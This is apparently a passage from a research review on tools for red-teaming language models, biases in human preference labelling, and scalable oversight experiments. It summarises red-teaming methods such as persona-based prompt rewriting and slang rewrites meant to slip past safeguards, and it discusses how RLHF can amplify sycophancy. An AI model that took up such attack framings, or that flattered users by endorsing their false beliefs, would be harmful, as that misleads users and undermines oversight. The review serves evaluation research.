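Weaver's map shows what someone could test, while other tools show what they have already tested. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) extends AdaTest, a program in which a language model suggests new tests similar to the ones a person has saved. Such suggestions could easily keep Dana on scam emails. The extended version, AdaTest++, therefore lets people ask for tests in their own words and displays their topics as a tree, with the number of passed and failed tests on each branch.

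If Dana had 60 prompts under "fraud" and two under "medical advice", she would see the imbalance immediately. But she wouldn't see that she had forgotten self-harm, because the tree contains only topics that someone has created. To look for missing topics, she could use AdaTest++'s ready-made request for the language model to list different types of tests.

The tree can also misrepresent the model if users leave out tests. Six practitioners at a technology company used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Two of them did not save arithmetic questions that the model had answered correctly, so their trees would have made the model look worse at arithmetic than it was. A third asked for sentences biased against Mormons but not for neutral sentences about them, and so could not tell whether the bias or the mere mention of Mormons caused the mistakes.

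Rastogi and colleagues call all of this confirmation bias. The request about Mormons could simply be a positive test strategy, which may have been a reasonable way to start. Discarding the correct answers is a clearer case of confirmation-seeking, because it removed evidence against the practitioners' hypothesis.

AdaTest++ also has a "not sure" label, which sends a test to a separate folder for later. The practitioners used it an average of 6.3 times each when testing a question-answering system, but only 1.6 times when testing a program that classified sentences as positive, negative or neutral. For example, it was unclear whether the program should have classified a sentence about a single mother working to support her children as positive. Dana could use such a label for a vague scam email instead of immediately counting it as a success. The study didn't test whether the label makes people's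 judgements less biased.

Together, the six practitioners identified failures in 26 topics. They created 27, but two overlapped, which probably explains the difference. The count is weak evidence of AdaTest++'s effect because the study had no control group. Rastogi and colleagues compare the practitioners' rate of 0.83 failures per minute with 0.6 to 2 in an earlier study of the original AdaTest. However, the rate measures yield rather than coverage, and people in the earlier study had a specific topic and starting tests.

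*Exploring Empty Spaces* (Yeh, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents Amplio, a tool that displays each prompt in a dataset as a dot, with similar prompts close together, so a gap suggests a kind of prompt that nobody has tried. The user picks a dot and creates variations of that prompt by adding or removing a concept, blending it with another prompt, or telling a language model what to change.

Eighteen professional red-teamers at Apple used Amplio to diversify a set of 1,000 prompts. They had about eight minutes with each method, in a balanced order, and produced 1,218 new prompts. Seven began with clusters that had few dots in Amplio's visualization and four looked for isolated dots, so the visualization influenced where some of them searched. Others began with controversial categories or with very short or long prompts.

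The study compared Amplio's three methods with each other and found no clear difference in how many prompts they produced. It did not compare them with working without Amplio. Fourteen of the 18 participants ranked the language model as the most useful method, though some admitted that this could be because they were used to such models. The study counted the prompts and collected opinions of them, but did not measure whether the new prompts exposed more failures.

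An empty area on Amplio's display may not be an important gap in coverage, because the tool reduces 768 numbers for each prompt to a position on a flat screen, which inevitably distorts some distances. People can also add prompts without adding a new kind of harm. One participant took a prompt about violence towards a neighbour's dog and had the language model rewrite it in Gen Z slang. The new version could reveal whether slang gets past the safeguards, but it makes the same request. Lee and Kahng mention AdversaFlow, a 2025 tool by Deng and colleagues that also uses visual displays to help professionals explore adversarial prompts.

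### When the AI does the exploring

If a tool suggests most of the ideas, a wider search may not mean that the person is thinking more widely. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people, mostly students, to look for biases and flaws in an image generator. Their tool arranges the contents of the images in a branching diagram. Someone looking at pictures of doctors can add "gender" under "doctor", and an AI model then labels every picture by gender and charts the results. The tool also offers AI suggestions, such as checking which doctors have a stethoscope or replacing "doctor" with "nurse" in the prompt.

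All 24 people started with a basic version that had neither the diagram nor the suggestions, and finished with the full tool. In between, 12 used a version with only the diagram and the other 12 used one with only the suggestions. They had 15 minutes with each version.

People checked more criteria with any of the three enhanced versions than with the basic one. They also tried more prompts when they had AI suggestions. But they bookmarked fewer images and charts per prompt, averaging 0.8 with the full tool compared with 1.2 with the basic version. Huang and colleagues used bookmarks as a rough measure of insights.

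The fixed order makes both changes hard to interpret. By the third session, people had more practice, which could explain why they checked more criteria. They had also spent half an hour on the same subject, and a few said it was naturally harder to find anything new. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who saw the full tool first might judge the simpler versions by what was missing.

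The middle session allows a fairer comparison, since both groups of 12 had equal practice by then. The number of prompts rose noticeably in the group with AI suggestions but not in the group with the diagram. Practice alone would presumably have affected both groups, so the suggestions probably led people to try more prompts.

However, the AI wrote most of what participants tried. It supplied 87 per cent of the criteria and 62 per cent of the prompts in the version with only suggestions, and 78 and 51 per cent in the full tool. This matters if an organiser is paying for human judgement rather than just a wider test, because people may not examine the AI's contributions closely. Many participants noticed mistakes in the AI's labels, but only about half tried to correct them, and many trusted wrong results.

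*PersonaTeaming* describes a tool in which the human supplies the first idea. The red-teamer writes a *persona*, a short description of an imaginary or real user, and a language model rewrites a starting prompt as that person might have phrased it. One participant described a product designer and got a successful prompt in which the designer, tired of working on accessibility, asked for a speech belittling the needs of disabled people.

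Eleven industry practitioners spent about 10 minutes changing prompts by hand, then 10 using a tool with fixed risk categories and attack styles, then 30 using personas. The paper acknowledges that practice and tiredness could have affected the later sessions. The persona session was also three times as long as each of the others, so a simple count of successes would favour it.

The measured results mostly concern differences between the practitioners. Those who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With 11 people, both figures are very uncertain. Plausible values range from 0.35 to 0.94 for the first and from −0.91 to −0.14 for the second. The researchers also reported only what held up in their data, which makes it more likely that chance exaggerated the results.

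*PersonaTeaming* concludes that editing seems more productive than writing more personas. This may be true for the number of successful attacks but not for the range of attacks tried. The participant who wrote the most personas had no successes, but may have searched more widely than a participant with four personas, nine edits and four successes. Writing new personas also leaves less time for improving attacks. A developer who followed this advice too closely could end up with many polished attacks based on only a few personas.

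The evidence that personas widen the search comes mainly from what participants said. Prompts generated from their own personas surprised all of them, and they said they wouldn't have thought of those prompts. Several found the AI's suggestions most helpful when they were repeating themselves. However, 10 of the 11 wrote a persona about themselves, including hobbies such as cooking and hiking. One participant thought most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group.

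A separate, fully automated evaluation in *PersonaTeaming* did measure variety. The standard method had an attack success rate of 0.153 and a diversity score of 0.592. Using a single "historical revisionist" persona raised the success rate to 0.257 but slightly lowered diversity. When a language model generated new expert personas during the run, both scores were higher than the standard method's, at 0.223 and 0.632. The diversity score measures how few words the prompts share, so two differently worded requests for the same scam would count as varied.

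### How the studies compare

| Study | People | Comparison | Breadth | Failures or findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20 graduate students | Same tool without the map, balanced order | 48% more clusters | About 11 failing cases either way |
| Lee and Kahng | 16 university students | Simpler tool without AI-generated tests, balanced order | 58% of categories, against 49% | 52% of tests exposed a failure, against 27% |
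| Huang and colleagues | 20 students and 4 experts | Three simpler versions, fixed order | More criteria, and more prompts with AI suggestions | Fewer bookmarks |
| Yeh and colleagues | 18 professional red-teamers | Three methods in one tool, balanced order | No clear difference in number of prompts | Not measured |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 6 practitioners | None | 26 topics | 20 to 28 failures per person |
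| *PersonaTeaming* | 11 practitioners | Manual and category-based sessions, fixed order | Not measured for people | More successes with more editing, fewer with more personas |

The best evidence that an interface widens a search comes from students working on narrow classification tasks. The studies of professionals either had no comparison without the tool or couldn't separate the tool's effect from that of session order. A trial could settle the question for red-teaming by giving professionals the same chatbot with and without a map, and counting the *kinds* of failure they found after several hours.

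### When a suggestion becomes an anchor

A tool that offers ideas can also narrow a search. When students tested sentences about feminism, those with Weaver's map covered violence much more than those without it, but they rarely covered science and technology, which the students without the map did explore. Yang and colleagues suggest that the map's ideas may have anchored its users too heavily.

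A shortage of time could have had the same effect. Testing ten suggested concepts leaves a student less time for their own, even if the suggestions don't influence their thinking. Researchers could distinguish this from anchoring by asking students afterwards what else they would have tested. A student who had only run out of time should still mention science, while an anchored student might not think of it.

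If an interface leads red-teamers to the same clusters, this could offset some of the benefit for a team. Suppose ten red-teamers working alone each reach four clusters, and together they reach 20. With a shared map, each might reach six, but if these were mostly the same six, the team would cover far fewer in total. Yang and colleagues measured clusters per student, which would rise in this case. Amplio's users mostly filled different gaps from one another, perhaps because they chose their own starting prompts, although Yeh and colleagues judged the overlap from a picture.

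The seed can also limit the search. If Dana enters "scam emails", she will get a rich and varied map, but only of scams. One practitioner who tried Weaver began with "challenges for summarizing a code script" and found the suggestions too generic. They became useful only after the practitioner narrowed the seed to novice programmers' difficulties with chart code. A narrower seed suited that product, but a red-teamer testing a general chatbot needs a broad search, so it may be better for someone else to choose the seed.

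Rastogi and colleagues came close to testing the effect of showing testers known failures. Before the practitioner study, they asked six experts in algorithmic harm to test a program that classified text as positive or negative. The experts worked for 20 minutes without seeing any earlier results, then for 20 minutes with a version that displayed known failures.

The first part shows what experts try when they have no example. One asked for controversial topics from Reddit, and another remembered research showing that language models struggle with negation. The experts also built on what they found. After the program labelled a sentence about missing a best friend's wedding as positive, one suspected that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

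The second part can't show whether known failures anchored the experts. They had already practised for 20 minutes, and the researchers had told them to build on the failures, so anyone who stayed close to the failures was following instructions. A fair test would first show the failures to a random half of the experts, then give everyone the same open brief and compare the topics the two groups explored. The researchers wanted instead to turn the experts' strategies into ready-made requests for less experienced users.

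The later study with practitioners contains a similar hint. The three who tested the program for classifying sentences received a list of 13 topics, such as age and body type, and each picked from it instead of exploring freely. They created an average of 3.3 topics of their own, compared with 5.6 for the three who tested the question-answering system without a list. But the two tasks were very different, and people who already have 13 topics have less need to invent more. People without a list can take their first idea from anywhere, and one practitioner started with simple arithmetic because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby.

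Huang and colleagues varied the starting point by giving each of four opening prompts, such as a couple on their wedding day or a chef preparing a meal, to the same number of people. The opening prompt had no major or consistent effect on how many prompts, images, criteria or bookmarks people produced. This doesn't rule out anchoring, which in Jansson and Smith's design experiment affected the content of people's ideas but not the number. Participants in the image study also had to stay on their assigned topic, which limited how far they could move from it.

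None of these six studies randomly gave testers different hypotheses or arranged an early success for only some of them, though both would be fairly easy to add. Lee and Kahng gave every student the same three test comments to start with, calling them a "consistent initial anchor". Giving half of the students a different set would show whether the first examples affect which categories people go on to test. To study early success, researchers could have a chatbot comply with the first request from a random half of the testers, whatever it was, and then see how long each half stayed with its first approach.

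Until someone runs such a trial, an organiser can help preserve red-teamers' own ideas, which a map might crowd out. Dana could list her own targets before she opens the map, then test some targets from both the list and the map. The organiser could also start each red-teamer with a different ten concepts, so that if the suggestions do anchor people, they don't all focus on the same concepts.

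## How first impressions and presentation shape preference labels

A wider search produces more varied outputs, but people still have to judge them, and the wording and order of what they see can affect their judgements.

### What an overall preference takes in

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowdworkers to check 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Other crowdworkers rated the same outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating.

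Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and changes to information supplied in the prompt lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of outputs, so the experiment can't show that people overlook errors such as harmful content.

People may have cared about factual errors but missed them, because checking a fact takes more effort than spotting a refusal. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale similar to kappa), and unreliable error labels make an effect look smaller than it is. The models date from 2023 and current ones make different mistakes, so the exact weights are now mainly of historical interest.

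*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines what labellers do when desirable qualities conflict. In an example from the paper, a user tells a chatbot about feeling tired. A labeller who mainly wants to calm the user may choose a different reply from one who mainly wants accuracy or a referral to a doctor, and the label doesn't record which priority decided the choice. In two safety datasets, the researchers found that labellers had wide discretion over such choices and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on such labels can closely reproduce the labellers' priorities.

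A checklist might make labellers consider more qualities. In Hosking and colleagues' 2024 study, crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall ratings. Their ratings were more closely related to the errors they marked than were the ratings of people who had never seen the list. The researchers conclude that the checklist influenced the ratings. However, the same people supplied both the ratings and the error labels, and someone who wrongly believes that a reply contains a false claim will probably rate it lower with or without a checklist. A fairer test would compare both groups' ratings with errors found by a third group.

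The average ratings don't have this problem, but they fit the researchers' conclusion only weakly. The model Falcon 40B scored slightly higher than MPT 30B without the checklist (3.79 to 3.76) but lower with it (3.66 to 3.77). Crowdworkers had found that Falcon misrepresented the request in 8 per cent of its outputs and MPT in 3 per cent.

### First impressions and a confident tone

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that the same model had written for a different prompt. These replies were off topic, but their facts were no more likely to be wrong, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

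The researchers suspect that people formed a poor first impression and then assumed the worst about everything else. Some may have misunderstood the criterion and called a true statement false because it didn't answer the question. In either case, the ratings of the ten qualities are not independent of each other.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or an authoritative style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compares how often crowdworkers and the researchers themselves found factual errors, leaving out refusals:

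| Style of reply | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In more assertive replies, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style, so their percentages are imprecise, but the gap between the two groups' findings is very large for assertive replies. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors.

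This is a presentation effect but not clearly anchoring, because tone can influence a judgement without supplying a starting value. It could still affect training. Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, although better replies may also seem more assertive. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in other ways.

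### The order of questions and replies

The order of questions can change labels even when the text stays the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6 per cent of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second. The figure was 41.3 per cent when both questions appeared on one screen.

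Perhaps people who saw only the hate speech question used it to object to anything unpleasant. The first question suggested no answer, so this order effect has no obvious anchor. Labellers might likewise answer differently if they are asked which reply is safer before, rather than after, they are asked which is more helpful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, cite a 2024 study by Beck and others as further evidence that presentation order affects annotators.

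The position of an option can also affect whether people choose it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

Preference labels don't always show position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examines human labels for replies shown in random order, and people chose the second reply almost exactly half the time. Individual labellers may still have had opposite biases that cancelled out. The three AI judges in the same study favoured the second reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 per cent of the time. A developer who replaces people with an AI judge could therefore add a position bias that the human labels lacked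 on average. Showing the judge each pair in both orders would reveal this bias.

### When an AI suggests the label first

An AI suggestion is much closer to the anchors in psychology experiments, because it gives labellers a possible answer before they form their own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect of such suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, five people labelled each of 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. They could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and a label counted if at least three of the five applied it.

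In the control condition, where people saw no suggestions, their majority decisions included 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the share rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the screen presented them. This means the crowd accepted at least two-thirds of the labels it would otherwise have left out. All five people agreed on 8 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and on 38 per cent when the screen had already highlighted them.

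GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People in the control condition took 54 seconds per quote on average, while those who saw suggestions took 66 to 79, though they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers. Seeing suggestions as text also changed which motives seemed common; for example, the label for basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 19 quotes instead of four.

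Labels that people choose after seeing an AI's suggestions can make that AI look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels people had chosen unaided and 0.79 against those they had chosen after seeing its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

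The change could be partly an improvement, because people choosing from 20 labels may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. In another labelling project, *WhoSaidIt* (2026), human annotators initially missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" implied that the speaker was vegetarian, but an AI identified the implication. Schroeder and colleagues couldn't separate useful reminders from anchoring because their task was subjective and had no answer key.

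Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with known correct answers. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", although the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong, in random order.

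The early suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled the later ones. This is good evidence against a strong, lasting first impression of the AI, at least over ten screens. But people who missed the early errors could not have formed a bad impression from them. Across the experiment, people caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

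The amount of work involved did affect how often participants corrected suggestions. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. This group made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. A preference-labelling form that requires a written reason only when the labeller disagrees with an AI could similarly increase agreement without changing anyone's opinion.

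People who liked AI and automation also missed more of the wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week earlier, in a survey that fewer than half of the final participants had taken. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

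Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so the results can't show how many of the accepted errors people would have made unaided. Isolating anchoring would require questions with known answers, a random mix of right and wrong suggestions, and a group that sees no suggestions. If people who saw wrong suggestions made more errors than people who saw none, helpful information in the suggestions could not explain the difference.

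Organisers can record a person's own judgement before showing them the AI's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* uses this order so that people can correct an oversight and researchers can see what changed. The project did not compare it with showing the suggestion first.

What annotators do before they rate an item can also make their labels more varied. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 annotators went through a procedure for drawing on their lived experience and 44 did not. Those who did gave higher average harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78), and their ratings of the same item varied more (a spread of 2.05 bits against 1.88). Part of the difference in spread may be due to sample size, because each item had about 20 ratings with the procedure and only 15 without it, and smaller samples tend to look less varied.

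### Reasons for a choice nobody made

To test labellers for choice blindness, Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better of two AI replies in 20 trials. After ten of the trials, Wu showed them a single reply on a new page, said it was the one they had chosen, and asked why. In four of those ten, it was actually the reply they had rejected.

In 182 of 200 cases (91 per cent), participants did not report that the reply they had chosen had been switched with the one they had rejected. The 18 reports came from only 11 people. One participant had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected reply, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

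The 91 per cent figure overstates how often people noticed nothing. A switch counted as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it in the written reason. About 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness, and nine described the switch in a later questionnaire although they had never reported one. In some of the undetected cases, participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something about it.

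The experiment therefore shows that people's explanations can be unreliable evidence of why they chose, but not that their original choices were wrong. Participants chose before the switch, and an ordinary labelling platform would have recorded those choices correctly. Someone can prefer the Venus explanation because it is accurate, forget the wording, and then defend the switched text on the screen. The replies were short and unfamiliar, so forgetting alone could explain many cases.

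Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50 per cent. Many pairs may have been too close in quality for people to have a stable preference, or people may have valued different things.

An organiser who wants to know which qualities a labeller considered could ask the labeller to identify the decisive passage before choosing, instead of giving a reason afterwards. This would prevent labellers from fitting an explanation to a choice they had already made, though the request could change what they notice.

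AI judges have a related weakness. Wu told 15 models, all older than today's leading systems, that they had chosen the opposite reply. When their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu instead stated the models' choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, they gave in at a median rate of 91.4 per cent.

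### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed the label on a random share of them, from none to half. Wu then trained two reward models of different sizes and tested them on pairs with unaltered labels.

*Accuracy* is how often a reward model scores the preferred reply higher. The *margin* is how much higher it scores that reply on average. The margin halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong in the smaller model and about 33 per cent in the larger one. Accuracy changed far less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were reversed.

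Random reversals act like the carelessness described earlier, because they shrink the difference between two scores without changing which reply leads. If P is the probability that a labeller chooses reply A, and someone reverses a random share e of the labels, the probability of a label for A becomes

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P)

In the earlier example, with scores 1 apart and P about 0.73, reversing 30 per cent of the labels lowers P to 0.59 and shrinks the score difference by almost two-thirds, to about 0.37. Accuracy on this pair stays the same. Reversing 23.5 per cent of the labels, a rate between Wu's two results, would halve the score difference.

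A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score leaves the same reply on top. Wu therefore generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, took the reply each reward model scored highest, and scored these picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and disappeared at 50 per cent, where the labels were no better than chance. By their own scores, however, even the worst reward models seemed to pick better replies when there were more to choose from. Because the check used another reward model instead of people, it measures how far the picks departed from the original labels, not how good they were.

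Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels in two ways. Reversing the close pairs, which had the smallest margins, nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear pairs, which had the largest, left it largely intact. In the smaller model, the preferred reply changed in 40 per cent of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed and in 23 per cent when the clear pairs were.

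Wu attributes this to the fact that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, but the Bradley-Terry formula supports only part of that explanation. A correct label on a clear pair barely changes the scores, so losing it does little harm, but a reversed label should push the scores strongly in the wrong direction. The result needs replication, preferably with other datasets.

Wu connects the two experiments by arguing that choice blindness is most likely on close calls. The evidence comes from the AI judges, which more readily accepted a false account of their choice when their preference was weak. The 91 per cent figure from the human experiment can't be used as a rate of wrong labels.

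Randomly reversed labels are only a stand-in for human bias. A labeller who trusts confident writing makes mistakes mainly when the confident reply is wrong, and other labellers may make the same mistakes. A reward model can learn that pattern and still score well on test pairs labelled by the same people, because the test labels contain it too. Random errors, however, eventually lower accuracy. They also had a systematic effect in Wu's experiment, where the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent reversed.

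### When the prompt's author also judges the reply

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that author-coupled labelling, in which people judge the replies to their own prompts, makes reward models more inclined to favour replies that endorse a user's false belief. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception probably holds it, and may prefer the reply that agrees. An independent labeller is less likely to share the misconception.

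Suppose one person in five believes that antibiotics cure colds, and a believer writes a prompt that takes this for granted. Labellers choose between a reply that agrees and one that corrects the mistake. In this invented example, believers choose the agreeing reply 80 per cent of the time and everyone else chooses it 30 per cent of the time. If prompt writers label the replies to their own prompts, 80 per cent of the labels in such cases will go to the agreeing reply. If independent labellers drawn from the general population do it, the figure is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 per cent, so most labels will go to the correction.

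The size of each preference also matters. For every pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer agreement, then average the results. They prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. Suppose people prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairings, but only 1 per cent of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing reply is dangerous. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09, so the reward model would favour correction on average, even though most people prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairings.

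The conjecture is plausible but untested. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave a higher average score to replies that agreed with the user on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts containing a false belief. When they used a reward model to pick the best of many replies to such prompts, sycophancy increased. These results show that the problem exists, but not that having authors label the replies causes it, because the study did not compare authors' labels with other people's.

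Independent labellers might also favour agreement because it seems kind. If the non-believers in the example chose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of the independent labels would still favour it. Prompt authors may be better judges in other respects, since they know what they meant to ask. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, crowdworkers judged replies to their own prompts, but the exercise is a poor test of the conjecture because they were trying to provoke harmful replies and may not have believed what they wrote. Researchers could test the conjecture by collecting prompts from people with known beliefs and randomly assigning either the author or someone else to judge the replies to each prompt.

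### Tired or distressed labellers

A labeller's judgement may change during the work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or distress could lead labellers to reward different qualities, such as immediate reassurance. They define a *rater state shift* as a systematic, sustained change in the labeller's condition, and call it a *confound* when it affects the recorded label.

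One extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a score that depends on the labeller's state. The reward model learns from an average across states. Suppose labellers choose the more soothing of two replies 40 per cent of the time when calm and 80 per cent when distressed. If distressed people produce 30 per cent of the labels, labellers choose the soothing reply 52 per cent of the time overall (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80). Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not change this percentage.

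Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparisons of ordinary replies. Public datasets rarely include workload, breaks or what a labeller saw earlier. A labelling company has much of this information and could run a simple test by showing the same pairs of replies to randomly chosen labellers at the start or end of a shift.

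## Whether opposing arguments and further research correct evaluators

A labeller who has settled on an answer too early may reconsider if someone asks why it could be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this idea in two experiments. In one, people with existing views on the death penalty read new research about it. Some were simply asked to be as fair and unbiased as possible, while others were asked to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The other experiment concerned how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

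Both times, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair. The request to be fair was the more obvious hint about what the researchers wanted, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain the difference. When judging a vague scam email, Dana could likewise ask whether she would still count it as a success if it came from a prompt that contradicted her theory about fiction.

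Later studies mostly support the technique, but with smaller or less consistent effects. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that car experts were less influenced by a suggested price when they listed arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated suppliers after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered two of four ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations and left the others unchanged. Those two differences are statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which does not account for the possibility that the technique backfires.

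Who supplies the arguments may also matter. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports that giving people counter-arguments to false information worked better than an older technique of having them write explanations for every possibility beforehand. This is encouraging for tools that write the opposing case for the evaluator.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two accounts of how the technique works. In one, people settle on a view between the two possibilities, and in the other, they become less certain. Either effect would improve the judgment of someone leaning toward the wrong answer, but it could worsen the judgment of someone leaning toward the right one.

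### Arguments for both answers

An evaluator may lean towards an answer from an AI system that knows more than they do. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to check such systems reliably. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods in *Confirmation bias*, which the AAAI conference published in 2026.

In Study 1, which the published version calls preliminary, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each answer, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and revised their probabilities. They knew that the model was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers before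 the discussion.

People's accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting the model's original answer. Those who read both arguments finished at 73 per cent and the others at 69, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate. This comparison was not planned, so it needs to be replicated.

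An invented example shows how such a gain can disappear from the total. Suppose evaluators answer 100 questions, and reading both arguments raises their accuracy from 28 to 48 per cent on the 25 that the model gets wrong:

| Correct answers | Without arguments | With arguments, no loss elsewhere | With arguments, small loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (75 questions) | 62 | 62 | 57 |
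| Model wrong (25 questions) | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 69 | 74 | 69 |

In the last column, a loss of less than 7 percentage points on the model's correct answers cancels a gain of 20 points on its mistakes. Even without a loss, the gain is easy to miss because it adds only 5 points to the total. With 384 answers in each group, as in Study 1, the standard error of the difference between the totals would be about 3 points, so a 5-point difference could be due to chance. On the model's mistakes alone, a 20-point difference would be nearly three standard errors. Recchia and colleagues found no offsetting loss, so the dilution of the gain across all answers more likely explains their result.

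The problem grows as models improve. If a model is wrong on only 5 per cent of questions, the same 20-point gain on those questions adds 1 point to the total. Researchers who want to know whether a method catches mistakes should therefore include extra questions that the model gets wrong, and report those results separately.

Reading both arguments may have made people more cautious in general without making them better at spotting mistakes. People who read them multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 for the others, but the difference between their reactions to right and wrong answers was not significantly larger than the others'. General caution can still improve accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50 per cent a person's probability falls. Someone who drops from 90 to 75 per cent on a right answer still gets the question right,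 while someone who drops from 55 to 45 per cent on a wrong answer now gets it right. The caution made people's probabilities worse overall, with an average error score of 0.376 against 0.329.

People answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the correct answer during the discussion. In another 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from its responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would work poorly against a model that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

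### Twenty minutes of online research

In Study 2, the main experiment, evaluators could check the model's claims elsewhere. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them at least $17.50 a question, and gave each 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. The evaluators gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's written answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half of the evaluators also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. GPT-4 was again right 75 per cent of the time.

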